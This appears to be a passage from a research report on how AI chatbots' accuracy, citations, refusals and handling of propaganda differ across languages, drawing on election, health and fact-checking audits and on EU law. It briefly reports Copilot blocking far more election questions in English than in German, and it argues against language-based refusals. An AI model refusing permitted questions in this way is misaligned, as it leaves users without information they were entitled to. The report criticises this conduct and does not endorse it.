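GDI's comparison of Claude with Mistral Large suggests why blocking outlets may work less well than hoped. Mistral never read TASS, RT or Sputnik during the test, while Claude did, yet both repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of 128 answers. In those answers, Claude flagged or contradicted the claim 60% of the time and presented it as true 28% of the time, compared with 20% and 48% for Mistral. When asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation,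 while Mistral once simply answered yes. The two models differ in many ways besides their sources, so this isn't a clean test of blocking against labelling. But it shows that a chatbot can avoid the best-known state outlets and still pass on their claims, with less warning than one that reads them.

Labels also have weaknesses. The system has to know who runs a site to label it, which requires the same kind of list as a blocklist. A label for RT won't appear on an RT article reposted in Azerbaijan. Placement also matters. In NPR's tests, Meta AI said a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France came from the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The answer mentioned the lack of official confirmation only in the sixth paragraph.

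However, wrongly blocking an outlet does more damage than wrongly labeling it. If a developer used FDD's definition of state-aligned media as a blocklist, Arabic speakers would lose Al Jazeera altogether, whereas a label would let them judge it for themselves. Blocking also does more harm in languages with few outlets. A Belarusian speaker looking for information about a new pension rule, for example, may find it only on a state news site. But readers in any language lose little if a developer blocks fake outlets such as AmigoNews and the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which exist to deceive.

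Neither remedy provides a missing rebuttal, but a chatbot can sometimes find one in another language. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher at the University of Washington, told NPR about conspiracy theories that had been debunked only in Turkish. The chatbot found the debunking and summarised it in English.

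## Credibility signals: citations, labels and referrals to official sources

After a page passes any source filter, the system can use the site's domain type, the links that point to it, reliability ratings and published fact-checks to decide how much weight to give the page. Users see other credibility signals: citations, labels showing who owns a source, warnings and referrals to official sites. All these signals may be scarcer or weaker outside English.

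| Signal | Used by | Why it may be weaker outside English |
|---|---|---|
| Domain type, such as .gov | System | Other countries use other endings, which a rule written for American sites can miss |
| Links from other sites | System | A language with fewer pages has fewer that could link to a good one |
| Reliability ratings | System | Raters mostly rate sites they can read |
| Fact-checks | System | Fewer organisations write them |
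| Citations | User | The search may find less, or the model may not search |
| Ownership labels | User | They depend on someone having recorded who owns the site |
| Warnings | User | Much safety tuning starts from English examples |
| Referrals to official sites | User | The office may have no page in the user's language |

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) scored the sources behind Google's health answers. They gave automatic credit for authority to .gov and .edu sites and a few named bodies such as Britain's NHS. This rule suits the American searches they studied, but a Swahili page from Tanzania's health ministry would get no automatic credit because the country's government sites end in .go.tz.

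### Fact-checks and ratings by language

The International Fact-Checking Network certifies organisations that meet its standards. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes*, found 185 of them in 70 countries, including some renewing their certification. Their main languages total 48. English is the main language of 59 organisations, while 24 languages have just one each, so a single closure could end certified fact-checking in any of those 24. Closures are a real risk because Meta, which has been one of the field's two largest funders, announced in January 2025 that it would end its fact-checking partnerships in the United States. *Lost in translation* (2023) put the share of certified organisations using English at 47.5%, compared with 32% in the newer count. The share probably hasn't fallen that much, since the older figure seems to include organisations that use English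 alongside another language.

Volunteer corrections are also scarce in many languages. On X, users can write corrections called Community Notes, which X publishes if raters who usually disagree find them helpful. Of the 671,358 notes that Stewart and colleagues collected from September 2024 to June 2025, 62% were in English. Arabic had 2,269 and Hindi had 391. Of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes, 42 had no published notes. Some of the difference reflects how much people post on X in each language, which the researchers couldn't measure.

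Of the non-English notes in which volunteers cited a certified fact-checker, 30.6% linked to at least one that writes mainly in a different language.

Ratings of whole sites are just as uneven. Wikipedia's editors keep lists of sources they have repeatedly discussed, with a verdict on each. Baigutanova, Saez-Trumper and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Reference Reliability in Multiple Language Editions of Wikipedia*, found such lists in only 12 language editions, and editors were actively maintaining six. They compared the four that were large enough and had explicit verdicts, as of May 2023:

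| Edition | Sites on its list | Of those, also on the English list | Articles citing a site on its own list | Articles citing a site on the English list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,156 | all | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| Chinese | 211 | 17.5% | 10.0% | 11.5% |
| Russian | 60 | 15.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% |
| Swedish | 51 | 54.9% | 0.8% | 2.4% |

The English list covers twice as many Russian articles as the Russian list does. A system that borrowed the English list would therefore have more ratings, but they would come from English-speaking editors. Those editors blacklisted the Russian news site lenta.ru, which Russian Wikipedia cites often. The data can't show whether the Russian edition is too lax or the English one too strict.

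The English list is also mainly a list of sites to avoid. In March 2023, it had 184 sites marked generally reliable and 872 marked unreliable, deprecated or blacklisted, according to *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia* (2024). An edition without such a list has less protection against bad sources introduced through translation. In the Uzbek edition, 73% of the articles that cited a deprecated or blacklisted site began as translations, compared with under 5% in large editions such as German and Japanese.

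Even in English, many sites have no reliability rating. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) studied the AI summaries above Google's results for trending American searches. A published set of reliability scores covered only 60% of the links that the summaries cited and 49% of the ordinary results on the same pages. Coverage of Swahili or Nepali sites is presumably much lower, and a system can judge an unrated site only by other signals.

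### Whether a verdict survives translation

A model can also judge a claim from what it learned in training. Most research can't show whether the model's verdict depends on the language, because it covers only one. The survey *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* (2024) found 154 papers that studied a single language, 148 of which used English.

*Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on the same 1,500 true and false claims in eight languages, without web search. It scored each model by AUROC, the chance that a random true claim scores higher than a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All eight models did best in English, by an average of 0.046. The two smallest models had gaps of 0.116 and 0.130, while the other six averaged only about 0.02. The worst case was Llama-3B, which scored 0.857 in English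 and 0.523 in Arabic, barely better than guessing.

Llama-3B did hold much of the missing knowledge. When the researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations for the Arabic claims, the classifier scored 0.871. They then moved the activations $h$ for each language $\ell$ towards the pattern the model uses for English:

$$h\leftarrow(h-\mu_\ell)R_\ell+\mu_{\text{English}}$$

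Here $\mu_\ell$ and $\mu_{\text{English}}$ are the average activations in the two languages, and $R_\ell$ is the rotation that best lines up matched claims. Without retraining, this raised Llama-3B's Arabic score to 0.841 and closed 75% of the average gap across the eight models. As with harmful requests in low-resource languages, part of the problem is that models fail to act on what they detect.

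Poor retrieved evidence reduces fact-checking accuracy more in some languages than in others. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, paired 190 claims with good evidence in English, German, Greek and Romanian, then corrupted the evidence in four ways. Misleading edits cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in English from 80% to 17%, and losses were larger in lower-resource languages. Translating the Greek and Romanian claims into English made up much of the difference. An LLM judge's scores for reasoning quality fell more slowly than accuracy, so a wrong verdict could still come with a persuasive explanation.

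Models' judgements of sources seem to vary less between languages than their judgements of claims. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) tested how models that read images rate the credibility of news pages. Translating the pages into Chinese or Spanish barely changed the ranking of the news brands, with correlations of at least 0.96. This is good evidence against the idea that a model trusts a page less simply because it isn't in English. But this consistency doesn't help outlets the model has never learned about, and small local outlets are the most likely to be unknown to it.

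### ISD's audit of election answers

The clearest test of how these signals reach users comes from *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a September report for ISD. It tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark, all with web search available. For each of ten US states, the researchers wrote 15 ordinary voter questions, such as "Can I vote by mail in Arizona?", and five leading questions about disputed claims, such as why Michigan is "against cleaning its voter rolls".

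In mid-June 2026, every model received every question once in English and once in Spanish, from an internet location in the state concerned, which produced 2,400 answers. Because the location and the question stayed the same, the comparison isolates language better than most audits do.

The team wrote reference answers to the voter questions from official sources. An LLM flagged possible errors, and seven analysts then graded the answers. They marked an answer incomplete if its core was right but a voter who followed it could miss a deadline, have a ballot rejected or be turned away. An LLM graded the answers to the false-claim prompts.

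| Outcome | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| **Voter questions (900 answers per language)** | | |
| Complete and accurate | 71% | 55% |
| Incomplete or unclear | 16% | about 27% |
| Outdated or wrong | 12% | 18% |
| **False-claim prompts (300 answers per language)** | | |
| Refuted the claim | 91% | 89% |
| Gave no linked source | about 3% | about 17% |
| Referred the user to an official source | 81% | 69% |

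The 27% is what remains after subtracting the other two Spanish figures. De la Fuente and colleagues attribute about 64% of the fall in complete answers to omissions. Spanish speakers usually got a basic answer that was right but left out a deadline, an exception or the full list of accepted documents. On whether voters can vote by mail, 77% of English answers were complete and accurate, compared with 42% of Spanish ones. Literal translation also made terms such as polling places and county election offices less clear.

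All six models did worse in Spanish, but by very different amounts. GPT-5.5 fell from 89% to 82%, and Muse Spark from 61% to 38%. The overall gap is too large to be explained by chance. Its margin of error is about 4 points, or 11 points if the six models' answers to each question count as one.

De la Fuente and colleagues give the gap as 16 points in most places but 14 in one. The drops they report for the individual models average just over 16, so 16 is probably right.

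The Spanish answers were as long as the English ones or longer, so shorter answers aren't the cause. By contrast, an older model, Gemma 2 27B, gave longer and fuller explanations in English than in other languages in *Truth Knows No Language* (2025), a test about common misconceptions.

On voter questions, the models cited a similar mix of government, civic and commercial sites in both languages, and government sites supplied 60% of all citations. The specific pages may still have differed. A state's Spanish page may leave out details that its English page includes, or a model may drop them when it reads English and writes Spanish. The audit can't separate these causes, so it doesn't show whether the state needs to fix its page or the developer needs to fix the model.

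### Why refutation held up and completeness didn't

The models rejected false claims almost equally often in English and Spanish; the 2-point difference is within the margin of error of about 5 points. They endorsed a false claim in 4 of 300 English answers and 7 of 300 Spanish ones.

This is plausible for claims that journalists have debunked for years. To reject the claim that voting machines switched votes in 2020, a model needs only one fact, which it may well have learned in English. A complete answer about absentee ballots needs many details, some of which changed recently. For instance, a court ruled in 2025 that Pennsylvania can't reject a mail ballot just because the voter misdated the envelope, and every model got this wrong in at least one language.

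The models handled vaguer claims less well. Five of the six failed to refute the claim in a question about "ballot harvesting", the collection of other people's ballots, in North Carolina. An illegal operation of that kind took place there in 2018, so a hedged answer may have been fair. The equal refutation rates may not hold for newer claims or other languages. In NewsGuard's audit of claims that served China's interests, chatbots repeated more of them in Mandarin than in English.

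An LLM's grading is a weak basis for comparing rates as close as 91% and 89%. The analysts checked 5% of its verdicts, about 30 answers, and estimated its accuracy at 92–100%. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) found that LLM judges often changed their verdicts when the language of the answers changed. GPT-4.1 Mini agreed with the correct verdict 78.8% of the time in English and 72.8% in Chinese, though the judges didn't consistently favour English answers. Errors of that size could hide a modest gap in refutation rates or create a false one.

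The difference in missing citations is more certain, because counting links doesn't require judging what an answer means. It also appeared in every model except Muse Spark. The fall in referrals was less widespread. GPT-5.5 and Grok referred users to reliable sources more than 90% of the time in both languages, and Muse Spark did so about 40% of the time in both. Most of the fall must therefore have come from DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude.

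When users asked about a rumour, the chatbots were nearly as likely to tell Spanish speakers as English speakers that it was false, but less likely to give Spanish speakers a way to check. Someone who distrusts election officials may not accept a denial alone. A test that measured only whether chatbots reject falsehoods would have shown almost no gap between the languages.

The audit's rates are less reliable as estimates of what voters see. Each prompt ran only once, so the figures for single models and states are rough. Five of the six models answered through developer interfaces, without the safeguards that companies may add to their apps. Copilot's election blocks in 2024 show how much such safeguards can change the answers in one language but not another. The researchers also chose states with changing rules and past controversies, where models are more likely to fail than in a typical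 state.

### Citations in seven languages

Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Truth*, tested the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview in June and July 2026. They asked three mental health questions in English, Spanish, Japanese, Ukrainian, Hindi, Nepali and Twi, a language of Ghana. One question was "What crisis resources are there for suicidal thoughts?" They asked each question ten times, five of them with a request for sources, which gave 30 answers per product in each language.

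Answers had an average of 12.3 citations in English and 9.2 in the other languages. The average hides large differences between products:

- ChatGPT averaged 17.5 citations in English and 4.3 in Twi. It gave none in 33% of Twi answers and 23% of Japanese ones.
- Google's summaries had no citations in 30% of Hindi answers.
- Perplexity averaged between 8.6 and 10.2 in every language.

Japanese has plenty of good health pages, so a shortage of sources can't easily explain ChatGPT's missing citations in that language. Perplexity's steady numbers suggest that a product's design can prevent the problem, at least for the number of links. With only three questions per language, the percentages are imprecise.

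Only 11.3% of citations in Spanish answers led to sites with the national domain of a Spanish-speaking country. Counting Spanish-language pages on other sites raised the share to 46.2%, and many of the added pages were on American government sites such as MedlinePlus. A general page about depression can help readers anywhere, but a page of American helplines is little use to someone in Bogotá. Everyone running the test was in the United States, however, so American pages may have suited them. The researchers identified the language from web addresses and didn't check whether the links worked or supported the answers.

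Some links had nothing to do with the question, so counting citations would include irrelevant pages as sources. For example, one Hindi answer about how doctors diagnose depression cited a page selling Broadway tickets to *Hamilton* alongside pages on the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale.

### Whether a citation means the answer is right

Three audits of Google's AI Overviews, all in English, suggest that citations are only weakly linked to accuracy. If so, the absence of citations from Spanish or Twi answers matters less for accuracy, though users still lose one way to check what they read.

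Agnoli and colleagues ran 3,610 health questions through Google in September 2026. They estimate that the cited page supported only 56.7% of the statements that carried a citation. An LLM graded the summaries Google returned for accuracy and completeness, using checklists written by doctors. These scores had almost no correlation (0.01) with how well the sources supported the summaries. Summaries without citations scored 40.4%, and those with citations scored 39.2%.

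Xu and colleagues found much better support, with 11% of 98,020 claims unsupported by the cited pages. They used simpler searches and a different checking method. They too found that summaries built on more reliable sites were not much more likely to represent those sites faithfully.

Accuracy can rise while citation support falls. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), an analysis by an AI company for the New York Times, found that Google's switch from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3 raised the share of correct answers to 158 factual questions from 89% to 94%. The share of answers that were both correct and fully supported by their citations fell from 52% to 38%.

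One explanation Agnoli and colleagues offer is that the model answers mainly from what it learned in training and the system then attaches pages that seem to match. They can't confirm this without comparing the same model with and without retrieval. If they are right, users might be able to check an answer against the cited page, but they can't assume the answer came from it.

ISD's results look different at first. On voter questions, only a third of the answers without citations were complete and accurate, and fewer than one in ten of the Spanish ones were. To see how strong a warning this is, let $U$ mean that an answer has no citations and $C$ that it is complete and accurate. Bayes' rule gives

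$$\frac{P(U\mid \text{not }C)}{P(U\mid C)}=\frac{P(C)/P(\text{not }C)}{P(C\mid U)/P(\text{not }C\mid U)}$$

For Spanish, the numerator on the right-hand side is 0.55/0.45 and the denominator is less than 0.1/0.9, so citations were missing more than 11 times as often from flawed answers as from good ones. The same calculation for Google's health summaries would give a ratio close to 1.

The subject probably explains the difference. When an answer has no citations, the model often didn't search. That does little harm on a question about bruises, where medical advice changes slowly, but it can do serious harm on a question about a ballot deadline that a legislature moved last year. The number of citations mattered much less than whether there were any. GPT-5.5 and Gemini were the two most accurate models, though GPT-5.5 averaged about three citations per voter question and Gemini about nine.

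A Spanish-speaking voter therefore has good reason to check an unsourced answer elsewhere, but sources don't remove the need to check. Links may be even less reliable outside English than the Google audits suggest, since Ki and colleagues found citation errors when the correct document wasn't in English.

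## Should the system behave the same in every language?

A Spanish-speaking voter in Arizona should get the same ballot deadline as an English-speaking neighbour, and hardly anyone would argue otherwise. It is less obvious that a chatbot should describe Crimea in the same way in Russian, Ukrainian and English, or send Hindi and English speakers to the same newspapers. The general argument for consistency runs as follows:

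1. People who ask the same question have the same claim to accurate and safe information.
2. The language of the question doesn't by itself weaken that claim.
3. Present language gaps arise mostly from data, testing and product choices, not from differences in what users need.
4. So developers should close the gaps.

### Objections to each step

A question can change meaning even when it is translated exactly. "Can I vote by post?" translates easily into Portuguese, but the answer depends on whether the person votes in Brazil or Portugal. This objection limits what counts as the same question, but it doesn't refute the first premise. It also can't explain differences between languages when the place is the same. In ISD's election audit, answers about the same US state were complete and accurate less often in Spanish than in English.

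A more basic objection is that users of a commercial product have no such claim, just as an English-language newspaper doesn't wrong people who read only Swahili. The comparison would hold if the chatbot refused questions in Swahili. But if it answers them fluently, users can't tell that it is less reliable than in English. On this view, users have a claim because the company offers them the service, so the claim is weaker for a language that the model can use but the company has never advertised. The company could meet the claim by improving the answers or by warning users about them.

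The second premise has to allow for what the language of a query suggests about what the user wants. Jang and colleagues treat a preference for pages in the query language as a legitimate part of user intent, and cite studies of working search engines in which users preferred such pages. But a user can want a page they can read without wanting a local source, and neither preference is a request for weaker evidence. A Kenyan nurse in Leeds who asks in Swahili about malaria may want British medical advice explained in Swahili.

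*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its model to behave, suggests a harder objection. Anthropic asks the model to imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message, and to choose its reply as a policy for all of them. If the people who send a message in one language differ from those who send it in another, the best policy might differ too. Anthropic doesn't apply the idea to language, and realistic numbers would rarely justify doing so. Suppose one in 10,000 people who ask about fertiliser chemistry in English means harm, compared with two in 10,000 in another language. Refusing to answer in the second language would turn away 9,998 honest people for every two harmful ones it stopped.

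One objection to the third premise is that some differences follow law or local custom. Anthropic accepts that what people consider appropriate on political and religious subjects may vary across regions and cultures. But most such differences depend on where users are, which their language does not reliably indicate. Law and custom also do not explain the largest measured gaps. In July 2024, for instance, Copilot blocked far more election questions in English than in German, which no law required.

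Still, the evidence for "mostly" is weaker than it looks. Researchers match their questions to remove differences in what users need, so they can't measure how much those differences contribute in ordinary use. The third premise is well supported for gaps on matched questions, but nobody has tested it for everything people ask.

Even if all three premises are true, developers have limited money, and spending it on closing the gap may not prevent the most errors. If a chatbot gets 500 million questions a week in English and 20 million in Swahili, cutting the English error rate by one percentage point prevents 5 million wrong answers a week, while cutting the Swahili rate by ten points prevents 2 million. Someone who cares only about the total would improve English first, but someone who thinks each user has an equal claim to correct answers would start with Swahili, where the error rate is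 higher. The conflict is less serious when a fix is cheap or helps several languages at once, as multilingual refusal training did for the larger model in the RefusEU experiments.

A developer controls how confidently its chatbot answers when the chatbot finds only bad pages, though the developer may fairly object that it didn't cause the shortage of good Swahili pages.

### Three meanings of consistency

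"Consistent" could mean that users get the same answer. The content of the answer $A$ to a question $q$ would then not depend on the language $L$, although the wording and tone could:

$$A(q,L)=A(q,\text{English})$$

It could instead mean the same standard of evidence. The chatbot looks for evidence $E_q$ in whichever languages are likely to have it, and states a claim $c$ as fact only if that evidence makes the claim likely enough:

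$$P(c\mid E_q)\ge t$$

The evidence and the threshold $t$ can depend on the question, because users need more certainty about a ballot deadline than about the length of a film, but neither depends on the user's language.

Finally, it could mean the same rate of error, so that wrong answers are equally common in every language.

These can differ, as in a hypothetical test of 100 questions about local events in India, each asked in Hindi and in English. Hindi pages lead to the right answer on 90 questions and English pages on 80. Both lead to the right answer on 75, only the Hindi pages do on 15, and only the English pages do on 5. On the remaining 5, the Hindi and English pages lead to different wrong answers.

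| Pages the chatbot uses | Right in Hindi | Right in English | Same answer in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those in the user's language | 90 | 80 | 75 |
| English pages for everyone | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| Both sets for everyone, with perfect judgement between them | 95 | 95 | 100 |

Using English pages for everyone satisfies two of the three definitions, because it makes answers and error rates identical. But it gives Hindi speakers ten more wrong answers, because the chatbot no longer uses the Hindi pages that had the right ones. The same-evidence standard rules this out by requiring the chatbot to check the Hindi pages whoever is asking, which would also help English speakers. Real systems won't have perfect judgement, so they would score below 95, and a system that chose badly between conflicting pages could do worse than one that used only Hindi pages.

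The same-evidence standard has its own difficulty, because the right threshold for answering may differ between users. As with the election blocks, whether an answer is better than a refusal depends partly on what users would find elsewhere. Suppose that, for the woman who asks in English about papaya-leaf tea, a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good. The chatbot should then answer her only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. The Swahili speaker may otherwise end up on a herbal seller's page, so a right answer could be worth three times as much to her as to the English speaker, which would lower her threshold to 75%. Equal concern for the two women therefore leads to different rules about when to reply.

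A chatbot can avoid most of this conflict by deciding whether to answer separately from how much confidence to express. At 80% certainty, it could answer both women and tell them that the evidence is limited. The common threshold would then apply to what it states as fact, and it could reply more readily where the alternatives are worse.

### Four hard cases

Crimea is a good test of the same-answer definition. Some facts should be the same in every language: Russia has controlled the peninsula since 2014, Ukraine claims it, and most states that have taken a position regard it as Ukrainian. The error rate is less useful here, because someone has to choose a correct answer to "Whose is Crimea?" before counting mistakes. Li and colleagues, for instance, counted how often answers agreed with Wikipedia.

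Their results support giving the chatbot articles from all the claimants, but selecting them by page count would favour the government that publishes most, which in English is Russia's rather than Ukraine's. Counting independent sources is sounder, because 100 copies of one wire report or one scripted article would then count once.

A chatbot should not infer a user's location from their language, because a medicine can be approved in one country but not another. Brazilians can buy the painkiller metamizole, which they call *dipirona*, without a prescription, but American regulators withdrew its approval in 1977 because it can cause a rare and dangerous loss of white blood cells. Someone who asks where to buy it needs the rule for the country they are in, whether they are a Brazilian asking in Portuguese from Boston or a tourist asking in English from São Paulo. The chatbot should describe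 the risk the same way to both. If it doesn't have the user's location, it should ask or give both rules.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for model behaviour, takes a similar approach to suicide helplines. Under these rules, crisis resources should ideally be tailored to the user's location. One of the example answers, however, gives the American number in full but only advises people elsewhere to check with local health services. The rule doesn't depend on language, but such an answer would still give less help to most people who write in Swahili or Hindi.

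When English and local-language sources disagree about a local event, the chatbot should not automatically prefer either. GPT-5, for example, gave a figure from an English source for India's share of the world's merchant sailors that conflicted with BBC Hindi's. Under a common standard of evidence, the chatbot would compare where the two numbers came from and give both if it couldn't tell which was right, whether or not the user asked in English.

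The opposite mistake is to rely only on sources in the user's language. When the main outlets in that language are state-run, the chatbot can end up repeating propaganda. Mistral's chatbot, for example, relied on Xinhua to confirm in Mandarin a false story that it had rejected in English. Excluding state outlets altogether would also be a mistake. Under the common standard, a chatbot could cite a Belarusian state news site for the date a new pension rule takes effect, because the government sets that date. It would need independent confirmation of the site's claim that an election was fair, because the government has an interest in the answer. If the only independent reporting is in Polish or English, the chatbot has to search in those languages and explain the result in Belarusian.

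### Expert scores in 15 countries

*Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics* (Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues, 2026) tested how the free versions of eight chatbots handle such subjects. It covered two sensitive subjects in each of 15 countries, such as caste in India, secularism in France and the conflict in West Papua, an Indonesian region with a long-running independence movement. For each subject, one group of experts wrote or checked a one-paragraph reference text. A different group asked the chatbots short, neutral questions during 2025, in English and in local languages, and scored the answers from 1 to 5 for neutrality, factual accuracy, balance and tone.

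The answers usually sounded neutral but were often weaker on balance. Balance scores averaged 3.50 for France and India and 3.38 for Peru. On West Papua, chatbots tended to mention "long-standing tensions" without fully conveying the allegations of abuses by security forces, resource exploitation and information blackouts. A chatbot that gave this bland account in every language would pass any test of whether its answers agree.

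Egypt is the most informative case on state-run media. Answers about Egypt tied with those about Brazil for the highest factual accuracy, 4.38, and several chatbots described the persecution of gay and transgender Egyptians in detail. Dragomir and colleagues attribute this to decades of documentation by human rights groups and the international press, which supports looking beyond a country's own outlets. But on elections in Egypt and Saudi Arabia, the chatbots described formal institutions better than they explained how governments keep control. For Egypt, some covered the disqualification of candidates and the jailing of challengers more clearly than others.

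Dragomir and colleagues conclude that chatbots risk reinforcing inequalities between the Global North and South. Their country scores only partly support this. Brazil and Egypt were among the five countries with overall averages above 4.10, alongside the United Kingdom, Spain and Canada, while France had one of the lowest scores for balance. The amount of accessible documentation fits the results better than geography does, but this too is an inference, because the study didn't measure documentation separately.

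It is also easy to read too much into differences between countries. The published averages for the four qualities are all multiples of one-sixteenth, as they would be if each came from just 16 scores, one for each of eight chatbots on two subjects. Countries differed overall by about half a point. Different experts probably graded different countries, and if one panel scored half the answers a point lower, that alone would produce a half-point difference. Chatbots differed more, from 3.63 for Meta AI to 4.59 for Grok.

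The study can't show whether an Egyptian gets a better answer in English or Arabic, because the reported scores combine the languages. Separate scores for each language would be valuable, since expert graders are rare in this field and automatic judges are least reliable on these subjects.

### What developers have promised

OpenAI has made the most specific commitment. The October 2025 *Model Spec* ranks its rules from "root", which nothing can override, down to "guideline", which context is enough to change. Unless the law requires otherwise, localising ChatGPT can override only guidelines. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) applies this to the local versions OpenAI is developing with governments, beginning with a pilot for students in Estonia. Localisation may change the language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law forces ChatGPT to leave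 something out, it must tell the user in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why.

This comes close to the same-answer definition for facts, and the notice would matter a great deal in a country that censors its press. But the commitment has gaps. The rule that the model should never avoid a subject merely because it is controversial is only a guideline, so a local version could in principle relax it. A separate rule against steering users limits this, since it counts refusing to engage with controversial topics as steering. The localisation promise also covers only OpenAI's own consumer products. OpenAI encourages companies that build on its models to follow the same principles but doesn't require it.

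More importantly, the promise concerns deliberate changes, and most of the gaps researchers have measured look accidental. OpenAI didn't decide to tell Spanish-speaking voters about fewer deadlines, for example. The more relevant rule is a root-level one on fairness, under which the model should apply the same reasoning and standards in similar situations. OpenAI's example is two identical mathematical proofs by students called Mike and Maria, which should get the same mark. The rule doesn't mention language, but it would plausibly cover a proof written in Spanish too.

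OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the *Model Spec*. In its own tests, overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Like the overall results in Anthropic's system card, these rates don't show how the models do in any one language. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The papaya-leaf question would test whether this guidance works as well in Swahili as in English.

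Under Anthropic's constitution, the model replies in the user's language by default, but a business using the model can change this. The constitution also asks for factual accuracy and comprehensiveness on politically sensitive topics, and for neutral terms over loaded ones where possible. Those requirements are compatible with applying the same standard of evidence in every language, but Anthropic doesn't say how they apply across languages. Google's *Our approach to the Gemini app* sets similar goals for balance on divisive subjects and for explaining refusals, but doesn't mention consistency between languages.

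### What EU law requires

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms and search. Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, reports that ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to be designated and that OpenAI has four months to comply. The stricter duties therefore start in January 2027 and include assessing and reducing "systemic risks", such as those to elections, public health and media pluralism, and submitting to independent audits.

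The DSA, as adopted in 2022, requires that risk assessment to take account of regional and linguistic aspects, including those specific to one member state. This wording isn't limited to official EU languages, so it could cover Russian speakers in Latvia. A designated service must also publish its terms in the official languages of the member states where it operates. But the law doesn't require equal accuracy or equal refusal rates across languages. The reporting rule most relevant to language gaps requires very large platforms to report their moderation staff and the accuracy of their automated moderation for each official language. It doesn't apply to search engines, and the Commission classed ChatGPT as one, so OpenAI doesn't have to report these figures for ChatGPT.

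The duty on media pluralism may matter more in practice. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that OpenAI's risk assessment should cover how ChatGPT's choice of citations affects publishers' visibility. If they are right, OpenAI would have to consider whether searching in English pushes Latvian or Greek newspapers out of answers about their own countries. It is less clear how far the duties apply when ChatGPT answers without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a related system that OpenAI must also assess, but the Commission hasn't decided.

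The AI Act does less about language. Çetin and colleagues describe it as a product safety law focused on checks before release. Before ChatGPT's designation, they argued that AI search fell into a gap between the two laws. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires developers of high-risk systems to use data suited to the places where the systems will operate, but a general chatbot doesn't normally count as high-risk. Developers of the most powerful general models must assess systemic risks, but the Act sets no standard for how a model's performance should compare across languages.

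The DSA designation could also help researchers find the causes of gaps. Vetted researchers will be able to request internal data from OpenAI to study systemic risks, and other researchers, including those at non-profits, will have a right to data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. A list of the pages ChatGPT retrieved but didn't cite for matched questions in Latvian and Russian could help show whether a gap begins in the search results or in the model's choice among them.
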